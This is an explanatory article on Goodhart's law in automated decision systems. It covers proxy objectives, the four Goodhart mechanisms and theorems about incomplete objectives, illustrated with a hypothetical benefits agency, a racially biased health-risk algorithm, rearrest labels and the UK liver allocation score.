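# Goodhart's Law in Automated Decision Systems

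## What an automated decision system optimises and what Goodhart's law says

An automated decision system is software that uses a score, a prediction or a rule to make or largely settle decisions about cases. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, and welfare agencies to flag payments that look wrong. The people responsible can rarely write down or measure everything they want from these decisions, so they give the software a simpler, measurable objective. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a stand-in tends to stop tracking the original aim once someone optimises it.

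### The parts of a decision system

A hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 files and enough staff to check 100. It wants to correct wrong payments without harming people who are entitled to their money. Its software ranks the files by predicted overpayment, and the staff check the top 100.

Each file is a case. The recorded data are the file's computer-readable contents, such as household size, declared earnings and the number of changes the claimant reported last year. The agency trains a model on files that officers checked in earlier years. The target variable, or label, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here the overpayment that the officer wrote down at the end of each check. For a new file, the model turns the recorded data into a score, here a sum in euros. A threshold separates the files that get a check from those that don't. The agency can make 100 checks,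 so the threshold is whatever score ranks hundredth. For files that get a check, the action is that an officer asks for documents and may correct the payment, suspend it or demand money back.

The goal is what the people responsible want from the decisions, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the system optimises instead, here the predicted overpayment. The discrepancy is the proxy's value minus the goal's value in a given case. Suppose one file has a predicted overpayment of €2,000. The check finds a real overpayment of €1,200, but the officer stops the payments for six weeks while waiting for documents, and the household falls behind with its rent. If the agency's managers would count that harm as equal to €500, the goal's value is €700 and the discrepancy is €1,300.

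Two errors make up that €1,300. The model overestimated the overpayment by €800, which is ordinary prediction error. The other €500 is the gap between overpayment and what the agency wants, and would remain even if the model predicted every overpayment to the cent. Standard evaluations catch only the prediction error. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), they measure how well an algorithm predicts the recorded outcome, and so risk approving algorithms that predict the proxy accurately but not the intended target. One of the paper's examples is child welfare, where critics have asked whether screening algorithms simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

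### Why people settle for a simplified objective

Automated decision systems optimise proxies largely because measuring the real goal would cost too much. To know what checking a file was worth, the agency would have to check it and then follow the household for months, and it built the ranking because it cannot do that 10,000 times. Some goals cannot be fully measured on any budget. A court that decides on release before trial may care about future criminal activity, but *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that nobody can observe all criminal activity directly. The paper also notes that in healthcare, medical costs sometimes stand in for health.

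Uniform treatment is another reason. Two officers may read the same file differently, while a fixed formula gives the same score to the same data. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that most institutions need legitimacy to function effectively. A public agency will struggle to keep it if its decisions depend on which officer was on duty. To use a single formula, managers must also settle, or at least hide, disagreements about what they want. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a criminal justice body that wants to detain fewer people before trial and also to protect the public. More data will not determine how much of one aim to give up for the other.

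Scale also encourages counting. *The Quantification Trap*, an essay on government by numbers, describes how experts on the ground have to summarise complicated situations for decision makers who never see them, and how counting is the easiest way to do it. Shared standards make the counts comparable across offices but take away the experts' discretion. The essay concludes that automation can begin only after people discard the "messy, uncomputable parts" of a decision. The benefits agency did this when it reduced a household to a row of fields.

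In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain that designers of a machine learning system typically have to write down an objective function, a mathematical expression of how well the model is doing, and that this function is only a simplified proxy for what they want. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy in the code) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). They note that some proxies are good enough, such as counting misclassified pictures in a training set, which has worked well as a stand-in for classifying any picture correctly. They also argue that specification problems are unlikely to do major harm in simple, circumscribed applications. That seems too optimistic, because ranking benefit files is such an application and a mistake there can leave a family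 unable to pay its rent.

Choosing a proxy involves more than technical work. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study of data science work in which Passi and Barocas found that people arrive at targets through judgement and negotiation. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the difficulty of measuring what people truly care about among the recurring shortcomings of systems that decide by prediction.

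### The law and its wordings

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper that contains the remark, describes the experience of running this approach as troublesome and at times unhappy. Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England, according to a profile in Central Banking.

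Central banks in Britain and elsewhere wanted to control inflation, which they cannot set directly, so in the early 1970s they increasingly adopted targets for a monetary aggregate, one measure of the total money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disrupted the relationships to some extent anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had targeted.

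Goodhart presented the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers, lists his as the first to refer to it. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By his own account, this was a humorous aside based on limited empirical observation. The observation can also be explained in more than one way. If a bank picks the best-looking of several past relationships, that relationship probably owes part of its good fit to luck, and would then fit less well in future even if nobody reacted to the target.

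In explaining his law, Goodhart says that it contains the core of the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that changing the method of control changes the behaviour of the people under control, so that relationships from the old regime no longer hold. He adds that the authorities react too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show success, and they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

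The version most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and treated this as the inevitable result of holding people to account by numbers.

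Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's law and arguably predates it (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

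The wordings make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship and includes the hedge "tend to". Strathern's drops both the statistics and the hedge, and is too strong if taken literally, since many targets remain useful measures for years. In Campbell's version, the distortion grows as the measure is used more, and it also harms the activity being measured. For example, a police force under pressure over its clearance rate, the share of crimes it solves, can raise the figure by recording complaints only after solving them. This makes the figure less reliable and the police work worse, because the force has no record of people whose complaints remain unsolved. Goodhart's version is the most useful starting point for an automated system because one can check whether the relationship between proxy and goal still holds once the system uses the proxy.

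Goodhart's law concerns proxies that looked sound in the data but fail in use, not proxies that were poor from the start. Rudner and Toner describe an example of the second kind, a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired, and found after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much anyone used the tool in practice. Its proxy for applicant quality was resemblance to past hires, which was a poor measure even before the tool was used.

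### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The controller (they write "regulator") is the person, organisation or program that sets the objective and decides how far to pursue it. It cannot see the goal G, so it acts on a proxy M. In the simplest case, the controller sets a threshold c and accepts only states in which M is at least c. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure, and the benefits agency applies a lot by taking only the top 1 per cent. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists all four in its review of earlier work on agents that optimise a proxy. The distinction matters because the mechanisms need different remedies. For example,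 better data will reduce the noise in a score but won't stop a claimant who has worked out the formula from exploiting it.

In the **regressional** form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + ε, so selecting for high M selects for both high G and high ε. An employer whose software admits the best scorers on an online test will get able people, but also people who were lucky that day. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental effect and say that no inexact measure can avoid it. The word "collapse" fits this form least well, because the relationship between test score and ability hasn't changed. The employer has only selected from the top scores, where luck matters most. In the benefits agency, the top 100 files will include many whose overpayment the model happened to overestimate, so the officers will recover less than the sum of the scores. If the noise were independent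 and normally distributed, and there were no other problem, these would still be the right 100 files to check. The size of the shortfall depends on the amount of noise and on how small a fraction of the files the agency selects.

**Extremal** Goodhart may occur when very high values of the proxy arise in circumstances unlike those in which people observed its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two forms. In the first, the model is too simple, and its error is small in the ordinary range but large outside it. For example, a lender might fit a straight line, with higher income predicting a safer loan, to applicants who earn between €20,000 and €60,000. Its best scores might then go to people who declare ten times as much, although the lender has no data showing that the line holds at those incomes. In the second form, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when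 wind exceeds what a gauge can register. The agency could encounter this through a faulty data match. Undeclared earnings are a fair sign of overpayment in most files, but the largest sums may appear where a program has merged the records of two people with the same name. A claimant entitled to every euro would then rank near the top of the list because the error is so large.

In the **causal** form, the controller intervenes as well as selecting, and the intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a college admits students by an automated test because the results correlate with later course marks, partly through exam technique, which affects both. If the college then trains every applicant in exam technique, applicants no longer differ in it, and the test predicts course marks less well. The training may still benefit applicants, but further selection on the test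 achieves less. More crudely, the controller can set the measure directly. The benefits agency would do this if its head office, wanting a better annual figure, ruled that any payment with a missing document counts as overpaid. Recorded overpayment would jump, with no change in how many payments were wrong. This is close to what Goodhart observed about authorities that want to report success, and it can happen without any misunderstanding.

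In the **adversarial** category, other people with aims of their own act on the proxy. For example, job applicants who learn that software scores their résumés can paste in phrases from the advertisement. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the "cobra effect", named for a story, which they qualify with "supposedly", that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarises the research as treating the gap between proxy and goal as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. The adversarial category is hard to reconcile with that summary, because the size of the gap depends on what the adversaries want, what they know and how much effort or expense manipulation takes. Goodhart himself returned to this form of the problem in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy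 and Goodhart, 2023), which models predictions whose inputs people alter with a known amount of effort or expense.

Some claimants hide earnings from the agency and would like to know which entries raise the score. Honest claimants can do as much damage. If they hear that reporting a change of circumstances makes a check more likely, some will report fewer changes, and more of their payments will be wrong. Officers also respond to incentives. If their managers judge them by the overpayment they record, they will be inclined to record the higher figure in doubtful cases, and these figures become the target variable for next year's model.

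## Writing down the goal and finding what the objective leaves out

In the benefits agency's example file, €500 of the discrepancy came from harm that the agency's objective omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this kind of gap with a mathematical model. The objective in their model covers only some of the things that matter, and they examined when pursuing it leaves people worse off than at the start.

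### A model of an incomplete objective

The model represents the state of the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature that matters to the goal. More of a feature is always better, so the agency would enter "households spared hardship" rather than "hardship". Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent limited resources with a cost function C that rises with every feature, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Beyond some point, increasing one feature requires reducing another. True utility U(s) measures the goal and also rises with every feature. The controller cannot write U down, so gives an optimiser a proxy Ũ that depends on only J of the L features. The other L − J are the unmentioned features. The optimiser then moves the world from its initial state through feasible states until the proxy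 approaches its highest feasible value. The model puts no other restriction on the route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. True utility is highest, at 20, when all four values are 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. When they ran the example from a starting point with high diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first,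 levelled off and then fell below its initial value. Every other pair of features in the proxy also ended in a loss of true utility.

The model contains no uncertainty and no people who react to the system, so it can't help with the €800 of prediction error in the agency's file, only with the €500. It also covers only proxies that omit features. A proxy can instead include every feature but weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition under which this can be catastrophic too.

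### Why unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

Suppose the proxy is continuous and rises with every feature it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it converges to a state where every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound.

The proof works by trading one feature for another. If the optimiser has settled on a state where an unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound, it can reduce k by a small amount ε. This lowers the cost without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on k. The lower cost leaves room for a small increase δ in some feature that the proxy does include. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so the old state was not the proxy's maximum. The same trade is possible as long as any unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.

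The theorem depends on the features sharing a resource. An unmentioned feature falls because it uses something that the mentioned features could use instead. If reducing it frees nothing for them, there is no gain from reducing it and the proof fails. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system therefore has to find out what the features compete for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result is unsurprising and that the end state may not be bad. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a case where maximising a proxy does no harm. Two features, x and y, are limited by x + y ≤ 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising the proxy drives x to its lower bound, which also maximises true utility, because each unit moved from x to y loses 1 and gains 2. The conclusion that people are worse off therefore requires another premise beyond the fact that unmentioned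 features hit their lower bounds.

### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. The lower bounds are left out for now. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that either violate C(s) ≤ 0 or have utility below u.

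They prove that compactness is equivalent to the following guarantee. For every utility level u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one feature, and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that if the lower bound of k is below B, optimising the proxy eventually reduces true utility to u or lower. They conclude that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off, whichever features the controller chose and whichever algorithm does the optimising.

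They also describe a class of worlds that meet the condition. They define the sensitivity of a feature as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility that a little more of the feature brings per unit of resources. They assume that U and C are sums of separate terms for each feature, and that increasing a feature always uses resources at or above some minimum rate. Compactness then holds if each feature's sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as the feature increases. Either diminishing returns or rising resource requirements can produce this pattern.

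### Two features worked through

Neth tests the condition on a small example. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x.

Utility is highest when the two features are equal. Then 2ˣ = 10, so x = y ≈ 3.32 and utility is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y = 0. Then 2ˣ = 19, so x and utility are both about 4.25.

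Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with utility 6. The limit is not yet binding, since 8 + 8 = 16, and an optimiser can raise x to about 3.58 without touching y. After that, it has to give up beauty for happiness at ever worse rates:

| Beauty left (y) | Most happiness affordable (x) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

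Removing the last unit of beauty adds less than 0.08 units of happiness, but that still raises the proxy, so the optimiser removes it. Utility starts at 6 and ends at 4.25.

Starting from (2, 2), where utility is 4, the same optimiser reaches the same final state, whose utility of 4.25 is slightly higher than at the start. Compactness still holds in this example. No feasible state has more than log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 of either feature, so neither feature can fall below u − 4.32 if the total is to stay above u, and the set of such states is bounded. Neth objects that the condition can hold in full while optimising the proxy does no harm relative to the start.

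The final utility depends on how far beauty can fall. If its lower bound were about −0.26, the optimiser would end with a utility of 4, the same as at the start (2, 2). If the bound were −10, utility would end near −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what would happen if some lower bound were low enough, but doesn't establish whether one is. The phrase "arbitrarily worse off" is easy to misread because it refers to losses across a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds. In a world with fixed bounds, utility can never drop below its value when every feature is at its lowest, however long the optimiser runs.

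Neth also objects that requiring compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that things can only get so bad. If u is set below the lowest value U can take, every feasible state has utility of at least u, and the set of feasible states stretches downwards without end, so it isn't compact. But a proxy can still fail when there is a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The true optimum and the proxy's optimum don't move, and the optimiser does the same kind of damage, yet compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

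The second objection is more damaging for automated decision systems. The benefits agency deals with 10,000 households, and its managers could reasonably believe there is a limit to how badly a year can go. If so, the theorem guarantees nothing in either direction.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacement conditions that do not assume compactness. One of them, **Minimal Balance**, requires that in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one feature the proxy leaves out is above its lower bound. An optimiser that converges takes all the left-out features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot reach any of these states.

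Missing the best world is a mild failure, and most human decisions miss it too. **Actual Balance** is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some feature k that the proxy omits is above its lower bound now, and that every feasible state with k at its lower bound is worse than the present state. If so, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

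The two-feature example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the true optimum has y ≈ 3.32. It meets Actual Balance only from (3, 3), so Actual Balance distinguishes the two cases, which compactness did not. With no beauty, the best feasible total is 4.25, which is worse than the 6 at (3, 3) but better than the 4 at (2, 2).

Actual Balance is also easier to apply because it depends only on how states are ranked. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks all states identically, as the replacement of x + y showed. To apply Actual Balance, the agency's managers need only agree on whether a state in which every checked household goes without payments would be worse than the present one, without having to agree that six weeks without payments is worth €500.

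Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem implies that feature k ends up at its lower bound, and the condition is that all such states are worse than the present, so the harm follows immediately. The condition therefore explains less than compactness was supposed to. It is still useful as a test, because it turns a vague worry about incomplete objectives into a question that people who know the system can try to answer. Neth defends it on the general ground that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded, so minimising everything a proxy omits will make things worse. This is plausible for a service that people have adjusted over decades, but much less so for one that already neglects feature k.

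Neth also defines two measures of how large the harm is. Here s* is the state that maximises the proxy, assumed for simplicity to be unique, and s⁽⁰⁾ is the present state.

- **Ideal proxy loss** is the highest feasible true utility minus U(s*). It is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 in the example, and positive whenever Minimal Balance holds.
- **Actual proxy loss** is U(s⁽⁰⁾) − U(s*). It is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative sign means a gain. It is positive whenever Actual Balance holds.

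Ideal proxy loss is the most utility the controller could gain from a better objective. If finding and maximising the true utility function would reduce utility by more than 2.40, the controller does better to keep the proxy. Actual proxy loss helps the controller decide whether to switch the system on at all. Unlike Actual Balance, both measures need utility on a numerical scale. The controller turned to a proxy because utility was too hard to measure, so in practice it can hope only for rough bounds on either loss.

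### What happens before the optimiser finishes

All the results so far concern the end of the optimisation. Neth acknowledges this limitation and notes that predicting how fast a proxy will fail requires further assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

In the two-feature example, the starting point determines whether utility rises at first. At both (2, 4) and (4, 2), utility is 6 and the resource limit is binding. From (2, 4), happiness is the scarcer feature, so trading beauty for happiness increases utility until both features equal 3.32, after which utility falls to 4.25. From (4, 2), every such trade lowers utility. A controller who watched only the early results would approve the system in the first case and reject it in the second, although both runs end at the same point.

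Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result in which any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, within some neighbourhood of the present state. The result holds if utility is concave, costs are convex, the proxy contains the features that currently have the highest sensitivities, and the optimiser reduces unmentioned features only to make room for mentioned ones. They use this result to argue for updating the proxy as conditions change. The proof doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood, and to choose the features the controller must know which ones matter most at the margin, including those that are hard to measure.

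Without efficiency, there is no safe period, because an optimiser might gain a tiny amount on a mentioned feature while destroying a great deal of an unmentioned one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best guarantee against this is to switch the system off immediately, for a gain of zero. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under a mild condition, that some proxy will improve on present performance if the system's capabilities are constrained enough, however little information it receives about the true objective. The proof doesn't identify that proxy, however.

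In the model, the long run means the end of the optimisation, which need not take years. The agency's software reaches the proxy's maximum among the available choices the first time it ranks the files. A system that ranks and selects may give people no time to notice a decline, unlike one that adjusts its behaviour gradually.

### Listing what the objective omits

These results suggest four steps to take before building or approving such a system: listing the features that matter to the goal, marking those missing from the objective, asking how low each missing feature could fall, and comparing the result with the present state.

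People often leave out objectives that matter to them when they try to list them all. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision such as choosing a summer internship, then showed them a master list and asked which items were relevant. In the internship study, 28 students who were in the middle of that choice had a week to think. On average, they had listed 6.8 of the objectives they ticked on the master list and missed 7.9. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. Executives also missed many objectives. When one of the researchers interviewed 12 of them about the aims of Seagate's new software company, each named, on average, 36 per cent of the 39 objectives on the combined list, and only one named more than half.

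A master list may prompt people to tick things they don't much care about, though the high importance ratings count against that. The researchers also had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to worry about omissions in a system that optimises, because the software cannot protect something nobody wrote down, as a human decision maker still might.

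Asking people to check their list of objectives achieves little. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tried six ways of getting 295 students to extend their lists, which began with an average of 6.4 objectives. Students asked to review the list and add anything they had missed added 0.55 on average, and four out of five added nothing. Those told that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives added 2.77, and those also challenged to add at least nine more added 4.87. Across all the groups, the students considered the additions about as important as their original entries. In a separate experiment, giving people four sample objectives at the outset did not help, and they missed more of the objectives they later called relevant.

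For public agencies, Bond and colleagues recommend that each group with a stake in the decision draw up its own list before any discussion. The agency then merges the lists and shows each group what became of its entries. The benefits agency should therefore ask claimants and front-line officers for separate lists, without first showing them a draft by the software team. It could also tell each group that its first list is probably half complete and ask the group to double it.

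Marking the missing features is quicker, but it is easy to make a mistake because a feature can be in the recorded data without being in the objective. The agency's model uses household size to predict overpayment, but that does not make the welfare of large households count in the ranking. A feature is in the objective if making it worse, while keeping everything else the same, including the prediction, would change the objective's value.

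To find out how low a feature could fall, the agency needs to consider the worst outcome its own actions allow, and whether protecting the feature takes resources that could instead raise the objective. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a choice among 10,000 separate files, because its proof relies on arbitrarily small trades. But the same mechanism works with whole files, since the software replaces one file with another whenever that raises total predicted overpayment, regardless of the effect on features the objective leaves out.

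### The agency's own list

Suppose officers currently choose the 100 files themselves. In the invented figures below, a euro paid to an underpaid household counts the same as a euro recovered.

| Feature | In the objective? | Present state | Lowest it could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments recovered | Yes | €60,000 | Not applicable |
| Underpayments corrected | No | €15,000 | €0 |
| Households spared hardship | No | 20 suspensions, a harm of €10,000 | 100 suspensions, a harm of €50,000 |
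| Households spared repeated checks | No | 5 checked last year as well | 100 checked last year as well |

The present state is worth €65,000, leaving aside repeated checks, which the managers can't price. Suppose that the software would recover €80,000. The agency should expect the number of underpayments found to fall to zero, because a file chosen for a likely underpayment takes one of the 100 places from a file that could recover money. The software chooses the files, but officers decide whether to suspend payments, so 100 suspensions is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If the software found no underpayments and officers suspended payments in all 100 cases, the total would be €30,000, an actual proxy loss of €35,000.

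Actual Balance helps the managers see which omission is more dangerous. Even with no underpayments corrected, the software's €80,000 would beat the present €65,000 if nobody lost payments, so the condition fails for underpayments. Suppose that no choice of 100 files could correct more than €100,000 of overpayments and underpayments combined. With 100 suspensions, the total could not exceed €50,000, which is worse than today whatever else improved, so the condition holds for hardship. For repeated checks, the managers have to decide whether they would prefer the present arrangement to any in which the same 100 households are checked two years running, and they don't need a price to do that.

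The number of suspensions is also worth watching. If no underpayments are corrected, the software's selection beats the present one only when there are fewer than 30 suspensions, which keeps hardship below €15,000.

The agency can also raise the lower bounds itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an optimiser holds every unmentioned feature at its present value, and the proxy counts the mentioned features as true utility does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They concede that this is difficult when the unmentioned features are numerous or unknown, but the agency can do it for those on its list. It might cap suspensions at 20 and reserve 20 checks for likely underpayments. With the cap alone, the total would be €70,000. If the reserved checks still correct €15,000, and the 20 files they displace would have brought in €10,000, the total is €70,000 + €15,000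 − €10,000 = €75,000, which is €10,000 more than at present.

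## Choosing the outcome the system predicts

The benefits agency's objective leaves out hardship and underpayments. It includes overpayments, but the software has only officers' records of them. A more accurate model therefore predicts those records better, but may not be better at predicting how much claimants were actually overpaid.

### How an accurate prediction can mislead

Suppose some of the agency's claimants are employees and others are market traders. Wages appear in tax data, so officers find every euro that an employee was overpaid. Traders earn partly in cash, so officers find only half of what they were overpaid. If the model predicts recorded overpayments perfectly, a score of €1,000 means a real overpayment of €1,000 for an employee and €2,000 for a trader. An employee who scores €1,100 will rank above that trader, although the trader's real overpayment is nearly twice as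 large.

More generally, let Y be the record, T the thing it stands for, and D = Y − T the difference. If the model is accurate, people with score r have an average Y of r in every group, so a group's average T is r minus its average D. At a score of €1,000, average D is zero for employees and −€1,000 for traders, so average T is €1,000 for employees and €2,000 for traders. When average D differs between groups, people with the same score have different average values of T, and predicting Y more accurately does not change D.

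### An audit of a health-risk algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers rarely see how such software works, but this team had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as data on the same patients' later health.

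The data came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

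Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at a given score. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation treats every chronic condition as equally serious, so I would put less weight on the 46.5 per cent figure than on the difference in health.

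The cause was the target variable, each patient's total medical cost, which the software predicted accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to discrimination, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

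This is a borderline case of Goodhart's law. Nobody gamed the score, and there is no sign that the link between cost and illness weakened after hospitals began to use the score. The flaw was in the data from the start, but cost looked like a good stand-in for health by the usual measures of accuracy.

To see how much the target variable mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only that variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

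| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models' predictive performance differs by a few percentage points, so a hospital that compared them on that measure might reasonably pick any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

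The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the new label included health and the measure of bias was also a measure of health. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording one. Even so, the experiment supports the researchers' conclusion that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the label, without a new statistical technique.

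### Rearrest as a record of reoffending

Courts have no comparable substitute. Tools such as COMPAS, which American courts use before trial, predict whether a person will reoffend, but their developers have to measure this by a record such as a new arrest, which depends on both what the person did and whether the police noticed. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about policing algorithms, which predict measured crime and so reflect the closer scrutiny that some groups receive.

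Suppose that courts release 1,000 people in each of two districts, and that 300 in each reoffend. Police arrest 200 of the 300 in the heavily patrolled district and 100 in the other, so the recorded rates are 20 and 10 per cent. A model that accurately predicts arrests will give judges risk estimates twice as high for people from the first district, although the true reoffending rate is 30 per cent in both.

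Switching to charges or convictions would not help much, because most of those cases also begin with an arrest. A court could restrict the label to offences that victims usually report, since detecting them depends less on patrols, but it would then be predicting rarer events and ignoring much of the offending it cares about. In the health audit, laboratory results gave the researchers a second measure of need. Without comparable evidence about unrecorded crime, a court cannot tell how far arrests differ from actual offending in either district.

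### Five years of survival in liver allocation

The recorded outcome can also cover too short a period. Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers donated after brain death to named patients on a national list, and the Transplant Benefit Score ranks most of these patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from that donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The stated aim is to find the patient who would gain the most life from the liver.

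The developers set a five-year limit because they had no longer follow-up data readily available, according to their explanation quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years out of a possible five for most groups of patients. Because the score subtracts expected survival on the list from this nearly constant figure, it mostly measures how soon the patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the list, which lowers their scores, and the calculation excludes the decades they might gain after the fifth year.

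In modelling based on patients at the Scottish transplant unit, median predicted survival for patients aged 60 or over was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, it was 861 days without and 1,573 days with. The median predicted benefit was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from patient organisations, quotes the finding that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients in urgent need.

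A patient group had warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Some later criticism overstated the disadvantage young patients faced. Narayanan and colleagues cite a liver specialist who told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The NHS replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes.

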